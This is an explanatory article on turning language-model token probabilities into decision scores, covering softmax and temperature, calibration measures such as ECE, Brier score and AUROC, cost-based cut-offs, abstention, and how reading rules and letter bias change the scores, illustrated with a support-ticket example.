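# Using token probabilities as decision weights in automated systems

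## What is a token probability, and how does a system come to act on one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each token is to come next. A token is a chunk of text, which can be a whole word, part of a word, or sometimes a single character. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A token probability is the probability the model assigns to one token after a given text. The probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary add up to one.

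A chatbot writes by drawing a token from the distribution, appending it to the text and running the model again. A program that needs only a decision can stop after one step. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give a model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". The more probable word becomes the label. The comparison also yields a number, which designers of automated systems use to sort items, to trigger an action when it passes a cut-off, or to set the size of a payment or a bet. Whether the number is suitable for these uses depends on how the system reads it, how the developers trained the model and what the decision requires.

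Suppose a support desk uses software to sort incoming tickets. For each ticket, the software builds a prompt from the customer's message and three options, which are (A) the company owes a refund, (B) the customer has a technical fault, and (C) anything else. The prompt ends with an open bracket, as in Jurafsky and Martin, so that the next token is likely to be A, B or C. A customer writes that the company charged her twice in March.

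### From text to number

The last step of the network produces one real number for every token in the vocabulary, its logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, in the form that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give for classifiers generally:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

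Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the double-charge ticket produces logits of 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.0 for C. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. If all the other tokens contribute 0.89, the total is 12.00, and the token probabilities are 0.616 for A, 0.227 for B and 0.083 for C. The remaining 0.074 belongs to tokens outside the list of options.

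Most systems discard that remainder. They divide each label's token probability by the sum for the allowed labels, here 0.926, and get label probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Some of the remainder may belong to variants such as a lower-case "a", and an interface that returns only the top few tokens may omit a label, so designers have to choose how to handle variants and missing labels. Rescaling does not change the ratio between two labels' probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds, equals the difference between the labels' logits. For A against B, it is 1.0 both before and after rescaling.

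Single letters make convenient labels because each is normally one token. If a label has several tokens, the system has to multiply their probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it.

Temperature is a number $T$ by which the software divides every logit before applying the softmax. On the same ticket, with the label probabilities rescaled as before, it has this effect:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
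|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

A low temperature $T$ sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows that the top option takes all the probability as $T$ approaches zero, and every option gets an equal share as $T$ grows without limit. In text generation, temperature controls variety, and Barolo's rule of thumb is 0.3 to 0.7 for tasks that need consistency, such as classification, and 1.0 to 1.5 for exploratory or creative writing. Engineers can also fit $T$ to labelled data to correct a model's scores.

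Temperature never changes the order of the labels within one ticket, but with three or more labels it can change which of two tickets has the higher probability for a given label. For example, one ticket might have logits of 2.0, 1.9 and −10 for labels A, B and C, and another might have 1, 0 and 0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities for A are 0.525 and 0.576, so the second ticket ranks higher. At $T = 2$ they are 0.512 and 0.452, so the first ranks higher. Raising the temperature lowers A's probability more on the second ticket because both other labels there have substantial probability, while only one does on the first.

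Commercial interfaces usually return the natural logarithm of a token probability, known as a logprob. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, smaller probabilities have negative logprobs, and the exponential function converts a logprob back to a probability. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google tutorial, gives the example of classifying the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as Positive, Negative or Neutral. In the sample output, Neutral has a logprob of −0.0214, Positive −4.8219 and Negative −5.6293. These convert to probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises Neutral to 0.988.

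Some models do not provide token probabilities. A developer forum thread from March 2026, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message from OpenAI's interface: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

### Where the logits come from

The same prompt produces different logits in different models, and in the same model at different points in its training. Developers now train most models in several stages.

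A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. Its developers adjusted its parameters to raise $\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, the total log-probability of the tokens that came next in a very large body of text. It continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so it may continue a question with another question.

Instruction tuning applies the same objective to instructions paired with suitable responses. According to Barolo, the early InstructGPT models were tuned on roughly 13,000 demonstrations written by people, while later systems often use millions, many of them synthetic.

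In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that score highly.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives unit tests and exact-match checks as examples. Training maximizes the expected reward over questions with known answers. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes this objective as the average of $r(o,a)$, where $o$ is the model's response and $a$ is the reference answer.

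Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, went through nearly this whole sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model initially trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by instruction tuning, then direct preference optimization (which learns from preference comparisons without a separate reward model), then RLVR. The intermediate versions are also public, so anyone can run the double-charge ticket through each one and compare the label probabilities.

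### Three uses of one score

In the support desk example, the software now has a label probability of 0.665 that the company owes this customer a refund. Two other tickets from that morning have scores of 0.90 and 0.40.

The desk might use the scores to order its queue. Staff then read the 0.90 ticket first, the double-charge ticket second and the 0.40 ticket last. The order would be the same if the scores were 0.09, 0.08 and 0.01.

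With a cut-off, by contrast, changing the temperature can change where a ticket goes. If the desk sends every ticket with a score of at least 0.8 straight to a refunds supervisor, the double-charge ticket stays in the ordinary queue. With the temperature at 0.5, the same logits give it a score of 0.867 and it goes to the supervisor, even though nothing about the customer or the model has changed.

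The desk might instead divide a daily refund budget of 1,000 dollars among the tickets in proportion to their scores, which sum to 1.965. The 0.90 ticket would get 458 dollars, the double-charge ticket 338 and the 0.40 ticket 204. Changing any one score changes all three amounts, even if the order of the tickets stays the same.

Software documentation most readily recommends comparing token probabilities with a cut-off. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) sorts news headlines into four categories and suggests automatically accepting labels above a threshold and sending the rest for manual review. Its ambiguous example is a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, for which the model gave Art 97.23% and Sports 1.39%. Together AI's *Log probabilities* has a small, cheap model classify emails and passes a message to a larger model when the score falls below 0.85. Dong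 offers two rules for the restaurant classifier: accept a label only above a level such as 90%, or call in a person when the logprobs of the top two labels are too close. In CAPPr's *Why predict probabilities?*, part of the documentation for a Python library that scores possible completions, a post can bypass manual review if its hate-speech label has a high enough probability. The same page recommends probabilities for "cost-sensitive decisions", where one kind of mistake is worse than another.

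### Measuring a score against outcomes

To check this, the desk needs to know how the tickets turned out. The table below lists ten closed tickets, four of which warranted a refund, with three invented scores for label A. The bottom rows show how each score performs on three common measures.

| Ticket | Refund due? | Inflated score | Constant score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
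| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | yes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | no | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | no | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | yes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 7 | no | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 8 | no | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | no | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | no | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **ECE** | | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.388 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| **AUROC** | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Calibration is agreement between a score and a frequency. In Guo and colleagues' example, 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The graded score meets that standard because three of the five tickets at 0.6 called for a refund, as did one of the five at 0.2. The constant score meets it too, since four tickets in ten called for a refund, but it gives the desk no way to tell one ticket from another. The inflated score fails badly, as none of the six tickets at 0.8 called for a refund.

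Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the comparison into one figure. The analyst sorts cases into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the cases:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{frequency}_b - \text{average score}_b\,\bigr|$$

Guo and colleagues calculate the ECE by comparing the probability of whichever label the model picks with its accuracy, while the table compares the probability of label A with the frequency of refunds. For the inflated score, the four tickets at 0.9 have a gap of 0.1 and the six at 0.8 have a gap of 0.8, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. The ECE depends partly on the bins. If one wide bin from 0.5 to 1 held all ten tickets, the average score would be 0.84 and the frequency 0.4, so the ECE would drop to 0.44.

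The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a refund as 1 and no refund as 0. Lower is better. Brier (1950) introduced it for weather forecasting in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to announce anything other than what they expected. His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the present scale for yes-or-no events. Ten real forecasts scored 0.19 on it. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. In a series of 85 forecasts, Brier found that the stated probabilities were related to the frequency of rain but that the forecaster needed to adjust his probability scale.

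In the table, the inflated score has a worse Brier score than the constant one, although it separates the refund tickets from the rest perfectly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that separation. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, show that the area equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. In their example, a reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Comparing every abnormal scan with every normal one gives an area of 0.893.

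The ten tickets make 24 such pairs. The inflated score ranks all of them correctly, for an AUROC of 1.00. The constant score ties on every pair, for an AUROC of 0.50. The graded score ranks 12 pairs correctly, ties on 10 and ranks 2 incorrectly. Counting each tie as half, that makes 17 out of 24, or 0.71. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the inflated score's AUROC would still be 1.00 if the desk replaced every 0.9 in its column with 0.002 and every 0.8 with 0.001.

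## What does each kind of decision need from a score?

A support desk can use a score with a high AUROC and very poor calibration to read the most likely refund tickets first, but not to pay out money in proportion to the score. *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (Singh and Rezaeimanesh, 2026) calls a use ordinal if it depends only on the ranking of the scores, and cardinal if it depends on their size. Its ordinal examples include top-k selection (keeping the k highest-scoring items) and cut-offs that move with the scores so that a chosen share of cases always passes. Setting the size of an investment is cardinal. A fixed cut-off such as 0.70 is also cardinal, even though it produces only a yes or a no.

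### Corrections that preserve the order

Engineers often correct raw scores by passing them through a function fitted to labelled cases. Suppose this function, $\psi$, is strictly increasing, so that a higher raw score always becomes a higher corrected score. Then for any two cases $i$ and $j$:

$$s_i > s_j \iff \psi(s_i) > \psi(s_j)$$

Every case therefore keeps its rank after the correction, and every top-k list keeps its members. The same is true of a coverage-matched gate, which passes a chosen fraction of cases. If a raw cut-off of $\tau$ passes that fraction, a corrected cut-off of $\psi(\tau)$ passes the same cases, because $s \geq \tau$ exactly when $\psi(s) \geq \psi(\tau)$.

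Transforming the scores can change which ones pass a fixed cut-off, even if their order stays the same. For example, squaring every score turns 0.80 into 0.64, which no longer passes a cut-off of 0.70.

Singh and Rezaeimanesh had language models predict whether a share price would go up or down. The models typically gave the more likely label a probability of around 0.97 or 0.98, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.47. Fitting a temperature to earlier data cut the ECE to between 0.03 and 0.04, but a gate set to accept the same share of cases as before selected exactly the same ones, because the temperature didn't change the order of the scores.

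Temperature scaling preserved the order there because the models chose between two labels. With three or more labels it can reorder cases, as it did for the two support tickets whose ranking changed between $T = 1$ and $T = 2$. This may be one reason papers disagree about whether it helps systems that abstain when unsure. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) cites one earlier paper arguing that calibration can make abstention worse and another finding that temperature scaling can improve it. It concludes that corrections that apply an increasing function to the score have little effect, since they rarely change the ranking, and that real improvement requires a method that can reorder the cases.

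Isotonic regression, a common correction method, can give different raw scores the same corrected score. It fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches the labelled outcomes, averaging neighboring groups where the outcome rate falls as the score rises. Suppose 50 of 100 tickets scored 0.60 called for a refund, but only 30 of 100 tickets scored 0.70 did. Isotonic regression gives both groups a corrected score of 0.40. All 200 tickets now tie, and if a top-k list ends among them, the corrected scores do not determine which tickets make the list. Singh and Rezaeimanesh broke such ties by the raw score, which reproduced the original selection exactly in 18 configurations, each at 20 levels of coverage.

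### Where a cut-off comes from

A designer can calculate a cut-off from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a case is positive, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a missed case, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and not acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is at least as good when

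$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \leq p\,C_{FN}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the cut-off:

$$p \geq p^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

Correct decisions often have costs, such as the price of a treatment that the patient needed. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that the formula still works if $C_{FP}$ is the extra cost of acting on a negative case rather than leaving it alone, and $C_{FN}$ is the extra cost of leaving a positive case alone rather than acting on it.

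If a missed case and a false alarm carry equal losses, the cut-off is 0.5. If a missed case carries a loss of 5 and a false alarm a loss of 1, the cut-off is 1/6, or about 0.17. A case with a true probability of 0.30 then warrants action even though it is probably negative, because the expected loss is 0.7 from acting and 1.5 from not acting.

Now suppose 0.30 is a raw score, and only 10% of the cases with this score are positive. The system still acts, because 0.30 is above 1/6. The expected cost of acting is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, whereas the expected cost of leaving the case alone is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the true frequency were 0.20, the score would still be wrong, but acting would be the right decision because 0.20 is also above 1/6. At a fixed cut-off, miscalibration leads to a worse decision only when the score and the true frequency are on opposite sides of the cut-off.

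A score can also become miscalibrated without any change in the model. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting probabilities when the share of positive cases changes but the positive and negative cases otherwise look the same. The formula multiplies each case's odds, $p/(1-p)$, by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. Suppose a score of 0.30 was accurate when 40% of tickets called for a refund, and the share then falls to 15%. The odds drop from 0.43 to 0.11, so the correct probability is now 0.10, and continuing to use 0.30 would be the costly mistake just described. The adjustment doesn't change the ranking, because it is strictly increasing.

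Medicine has the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines $B$ as the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ as the net harm of treating someone who does not. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above $1/(1 + B/H)$, which equals $H/(H+B)$. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that this derivation assumes the probability and the value of the outcomes are independent. The assumption fails if doctors define the disease by the event that the treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot, because the calculation then counts the event twice.

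It seems safer to account for how bad each kind of mistake is in the cut-off, where the effect is easy to calculate, than in the prompt. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested the prompt approach with four models and the records of 768 patients. The models labelled each patient's risk of diabetes as HIGH or LOW, and the prompt stated how many times worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. The log-odds of HIGH should rise as misses become worse and fall as false alarms do. They moved in both correct directions and kept the ratios in the correct order in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing.

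Sometimes the costs differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent transaction and earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate one. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 transaction if the probability of fraud is above 0.40, a $100 transaction above 0.15 and a $1,000 transaction above 0.04. Because the threshold changes with the amount, the bank needs a score that is accurate over a wide range of probabilities.

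Ranking cases by expected loss depends on the size of the scores, not just their order. A 0.5 chance of losing $200 is worse than a 0.9 chance of losing $100, because the expected losses are $100 and $90. Squaring the scores preserves their order but changes the expected losses to $50 and $81, which reverses the ranking.

A decision that needs only a single cut-off doesn't require calibrated scores. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, an older type of statistical model, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He suggests using data to find the raw score that corresponds to $p^*$. Ling and Sheng describe a method that searches labelled cases for the best cut-off, and say that it needs only an accurate ranking. For example, if a true frequency of 1/6 corresponds to a raw score of 0.45, the system can use 0.45 as its cut-off. A new model or prompt can change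 the relationship between scores and frequencies, so the search should be repeated after either changes.

### Passing a case to someone else

Many systems have a third option, declining to decide. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for using it. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state the rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a system should abstain when the expected loss of its best available answer is higher than the loss from abstaining. If every error has a loss of 1 and a human review has a loss of 0.2, the system should answer only when its top label has a probability of at least 0.8.

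With unequal costs and the option of review, there are two cut-offs. Suppose again that a miss costs 5 and a false alarm 1, and that a reviewer charges 0.3 and is always right. Leaving the case alone costs $5p$ on average, which is below 0.3 when $p$ is under 0.06. Acting costs $1-p$ on average, which is below 0.3 when $p$ is over 0.70. Cases in between should go to the reviewer. The raw score of 0.30 with a true frequency of 0.10 would then do no harm, because both numbers fall between the cut-offs.

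Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds of this sort for doctors who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat straight away. Both thresholds also depend on the test's reliability and risks.

A designer who cannot assign a penalty to abstention can instead fix the share of cases the system must answer and minimize the errors among them, or fix an acceptable error rate and answer as many cases as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule has the same form in both cases as it does when the penalty is known. The system answers cases whose expected loss is below some threshold and abstains on those above it, sometimes choosing at random for cases exactly at the threshold.

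The versions differ in what the designer needs to set the threshold. To answer a fixed share of cases, the designer needs only a score that ranks cases correctly, and can set the threshold on unlabelled cases. A target error rate also requires only correct ranking, but the designer needs labelled cases to find where the error rate reaches the target. With an explicit penalty, the designer needs either a calibrated score or enough labelled data to find the equivalent cut-off on the raw score.

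### Separating calibration from resolution

The Brier score measures a score's quality over many possible cut-offs. If $C_{FP} = c$ and $C_{FN} = 1 - c$, the best cut-off is $c$, and we can average the cost over all values of $c$ from 0 to 1. A positive case with score $s$ is a miss whenever $c$ is above $s$, so its average cost is $\int_s^1 (1-c)\,dc = (1-s)^2/2$. For a negative case, the average cost is $\int_0^s c\,dc = s^2/2$. Each is half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average cost.

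ECE has no such connection to cost. In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) cite published results on a set of trivia questions where the calibrated methods had the best ECE but the uncorrected baseline had the best Brier score. The calibration methods had made the scores less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. They argue that a user choosing between such systems should take the one with the lower Brier score.

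Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - s_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $n_k$ of the $N$ cases have the score $s_k$, $f_k$ is the frequency of positives among them, and $\bar f$ is the frequency of positives overall. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much the frequency of positives varies between scores. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

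Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation of the split. The reliability term is the drop in the Brier score when every score is replaced with the observed frequency for that score. Resolution is the amount by which these replacements beat a constant forecast of $\bar f$, and uncertainty is the Brier score of that constant forecast. If an analyst first sorts continuous scores into bins, Murphy's three terms generally do not add up exactly to the original Brier score.

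For the three invented scores on the ten refund tickets, the parts are:

| Score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 0.388 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.388 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Graded | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The inflated score has the worst Brier score, but changing its 0.9s to 1 and its 0.8s to 0 would reduce that to zero. The constant score cannot be fixed this way, because no function of it can separate the tickets. In general, a strictly increasing correction can change reliability but not resolution, because it never merges or splits groups of cases that share a score. Isotonic regression can merge groups, which can lower resolution.

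### How much selection can gain

A system may accept only its highest-scoring cases to try to be right more often. Rabanser and Papernot compare such systems with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong ones. If a model is right on 80% of all cases, the ideal system would be 100% accurate when accepting up to 80% of them and 89% accurate when accepting 90%. Real systems do worse, partly because they rank some wrong answers above right ones and partly because some cases are inherently unpredictable.

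Singh and Rezaeimanesh show that resolution limits the gain. Let $\varphi$ be the fraction of cases the system keeps. The gain in accuracy equals the covariance between the frequency of correct answers at each score and an indicator for being kept, divided by $\varphi$. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which here are $\sqrt{\text{resolution}}$ and $\sqrt{\varphi(1-\varphi)}$. Therefore:

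$$|\text{gain}| \leq \sqrt{\text{resolution} \times \frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}}$$

The same bound applies to the frequency of refunds among the ten tickets. Keeping the top half by the graded score raises that frequency from 0.4 to 0.6. This is the largest increase possible, since the bound is $\sqrt{0.04 \times 1} = 0.2$.

In the share-price predictions, uncertainty was about 0.249, and resolution was at most 0.4% of that, or roughly 0.001. If the system keeps the top 10% of cases, $(1-\varphi)/\varphi$ is 9 and the gain can be at most $\sqrt{0.001 \times 9}$, or about 9.5 percentage points. For the configuration with the lowest resolution, the limit is about 4 points. The actual gain may be much smaller. The bound is less informative for very short lists, since keeping only the top 1% would raise the 9.5-point limit to 31 points.

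### Matching the use to the score

Setting stakes is the most demanding use of a score, because any error in the score changes the amount at risk. Under the Kelly rule for even-money bets, a bettor stakes a fraction $2p-1$ of their capital, where $p$ is the probability of winning. If the score is 0.60 but the true probability is 0.55, the bettor stakes 20% of their capital instead of 10%. The table shows what each use requires.

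| Use | Type | What the score must provide | Can a strictly increasing correction change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k list | Ordinal | Correct order, especially around the last place on the list | No |
| Abstention with fixed coverage | Ordinal | Correct order of the risk of error | No |
| Abstention at a stated price | Cardinal | Accurate probabilities around the cut-offs | Yes |
| Fixed cut-off | Cardinal | True frequencies on the same side of the cut-off as the scores | Yes |
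| Expected cost, with costs that vary by case | Cardinal | Calibration over the whole range of cut-offs | Yes |
| Stake | Cardinal | Calibration at every score that leads to a bet, along with the payoffs | Yes |

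## How much does the number depend on how it is read off?

A bettor who sets stakes by a score needs the score to be accurate, but two programs can take different scores from the same output of the same model. Suppose the support desk asks whether the company owes a refund, with A for yes and B for no. For one ticket, the model gives the token "A" a probability of 0.50, " A" (with a space in front) 0.10, "B" 0.30 and all other text 0.10. Depending on how its programmer wrote it, the desk's software could report any of these scores:

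| Reading rule | Score for A |
|---|---|
| "A" alone, without rescaling | 0.50 |
| Both forms of A, without rescaling | 0.60 |
| "A" against "B", rescaled | 0.625 |
| Both forms of A against "B", rescaled | 0.667 |
| " A" overwrites "A" in memory, then rescaled | 0.25 |
| Only the top token is visible, and B counts as zero | 1.00 |

At a cut-off of 0.65, the ticket passes under two of the six rules. On an even-money bet, a bettor following the Kelly rule would stake 25% of their capital at a probability of 0.625, 33% at 0.667 and all of it at 1.00.

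### Which tokens count as a label

The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, treats "A", " A" (with a leading space) and "a" as different tokens, so the network computes a separate logit for each. The last characters of the prompt affect which form is most likely. After an open bracket, for instance, a letter without a space is the natural continuation.

A person reading the reply would accept either form as the answer A, so it makes sense to add their probabilities. The resulting 0.667 is the probability that the model picks A, given that its next token is one of the two labels. The probabilities for the forms of B need to be added in the same way.

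This choice can change the order of cases as well as their scores. Suppose a second ticket has 0.56 on "A", 0.32 on "B" and nothing on " A". It scores 0.636 under either rule, so it ranks above the first ticket if the software counts only exact tokens (the first ticket scores 0.625) and below it if the software adds the variants (0.667).

Variants also take up space in the list of alternatives that an interface returns. OpenAI's headline classifier requested the two most likely tokens, and for two headlines the list contained no rival category. For a headline about a smartphone, both tokens printed as "Technology", with logprobs of 0.0 and −18.75. For one about a mayor's transport plan, they were "Politics" and "Polit".

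*ReGround* (Basch, Qu and Gurevych, 2026) used language models to judge whether a passage of a scientific paper helps to address a reviewer's comment, and ranked the passages by the probability of the positive label. Its program strips the spaces from each token before matching it to a label. This is sensible, but any program that does it may produce two entries called "A" and has to add their probabilities. If the second entry replaces the first, the ticket's score becomes 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30) = 0.25, and the decision changes to B.

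### Probability outside the labels

Rescaling drops the 0.10 probability of other text. If the model had given "A" only 0.05 and "B" 0.03, the exact-token score would still be 0.625, even though the model would have been 92% likely to write something else.

*JET* (Ding, 2026), which describes a program for scoring fixed lists of answers on consumer graphics cards, gives an example of the same thing. Likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.02 become 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling. Ding notes that adding or duplicating a candidate also changes these figures. A third answer at 0.02 would lower the first from 0.75 to 0.60 without any change in the model or the question.

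A low total probability for the labels may mean that the model was about to refuse, ask for more information or start with an introductory phrase. A system that records this total alongside the rescaled score can send such cases to a person. If it keeps only the rescaled score, it can't distinguish these cases from the rest.

### Where the answer begins

Many programs read the label probabilities at the first token of the reply. *"My Answer is C"* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gave chat models survey questions and checked whether the option with the highest first-token probability matched the one the model chose in its written answer. For some models, the two differed in more than 60% of cases. A model that opens with "Sure" or "I" has not yet reached its answer, so the small probabilities of the labels at that point may not reflect the answer it is about to write.

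In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate each of 96,800 journal articles five times on the four-point scale of Britain's national research assessment. In one sample reply, "Score: 3*", the most likely first token was "Score", with a probability of 0.774. The only digit among the five most likely first tokens was "3", at 0.0006. A program that read the rating from the first token and rescaled over the digits in that list would have given a rating of 3 a probability of 1.

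Thelwall and Yang instead read the probabilities at the first token that gave a rating, which in this case was the fourth token of the reply. "3" had a probability of 0.9968, "2" had 0.0032 and "4" had 0.00005. Across the dataset, probabilities read this way closely matched how often the model gave each rating when asked about the same article repeatedly. The mismatch therefore seems avoidable for short replies of this kind.

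The program still needs a rule for finding the answer in the reply. Thelwall and Yang took the first rating and limited replies to five tokens, so the occasional reply that began "Based on the provided abstract" yielded no score. Basch and colleagues checked the last character and, if that failed, searched backwards for a label. They retried badly formatted replies a fixed number of times before marking them as failures. For a reply such as "A is tempting, but B", the program would read the probabilities at A under the first rule and at B under the second.

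### Labels with several tokens

If the labels are words or phrases, the program has to combine several token probabilities. Suppose "refund" is one token with a probability of 0.30, and "technical fault" is two tokens with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.95. There are at least three ways to compare them:

| Method | "refund" | "technical fault" | Rescaled score for "refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
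| Product of the tokens | 0.30 | 0.2375 | 0.56 |
| Average logprob per token, converted back | 0.30 | 0.487 | 0.38 |

Using the first token alone takes little compute, but it cannot separate "technical fault" from "technical question". Multiplying the probabilities of all the label's tokens gives the probability that the model's reply starts with exactly that text. This product tends to favor short labels, since every extra token multiplies it by a number no greater than one. OpenAI mentions the average logprob as another common way to choose between generated sentences. Averaging removes the penalty on length, but it favors labels whose later tokens are easy to guess. Here "fault" is almost certain after "technical", which is enough to put the longer label ahead. The average is also not the probability of any text.

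Ding multiplies the token probabilities without correcting for length, and leaves out the token that ends the reply. A label therefore has an advantage over any longer label that begins with it. "Refund refused" can never score higher than "refund", because the probability of "refund" includes every reply that begins with that word.

### Scoring letters

Letters avoid these complications, but models can favor a particular letter or position regardless of the option's content. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* and traced most of this bias to the letters and a smaller part to the options' positions.

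A simple model of the bias treats the log-odds as the sum of the evidence for the first option, $e$, and a fixed lean towards the letter A, $b$:

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e + b$$

If the software swaps the options and queries the model again, the log-odds become $-e + b$. Half the difference between the original log-odds and the swapped log-odds is $e$. In the refund example, A had a label probability of 0.667 when it meant that a refund was due, so the log-odds were 0.69. Suppose that after the swap, when A means that no refund is due, its probability is still 0.55, so the log-odds are 0.20. The evidence for a refund is (0.69 − 0.20)/2, or about 0.25, which corresponds to a probability of 0.56, so most of the original lean towards A came from the letter.

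With two labels, a bias that is the same for every ticket does not change the order of a ranked queue, but it makes a fixed cut-off admit too many tickets. A bias that varies from ticket to ticket also distorts the ranking. Swapping the options corrects for this only if the bias is the same in both of a ticket's prompts.

More recent evidence suggests that the order of a list can matter very little to a ranking. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used language models to detect moral themes in text. For each of five themes, such as care or fairness, the model wrote 1 if the theme was relevant and 0 if not. Reordering the themes in the prompt hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's AUROC on a set of tweets. For sanctity, it stayed between 0.73 and 0.74. Rewording the instructions changed the AUROC by no more than 0.01 for any theme.

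This is reassuring for uses that only rank cases, but AUROC depends only on order, so the result may not hold for cut-offs. The experiment also reordered the questions rather than the possible answers, which were always 0 and 1, so it provides little evidence about a preference for the letter A.

### Scoring the text of the answer

A program can avoid letters by scoring the words of each answer, as Ding does. The probability of an answer is then split among its different wordings. Suppose the model gives 0.05 to "refund owed" and 0.10 to "technical fault", which are the allowed answers, and 0.30 to "money back", which is not on the list. The program chooses "technical fault", although the model put 0.35 on the two phrases that mean a refund.

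Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, using models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generation. They proposed comparing each answer's probability after the question with its probability after a generic prompt, so that an answer is not chosen merely because its wording is common.

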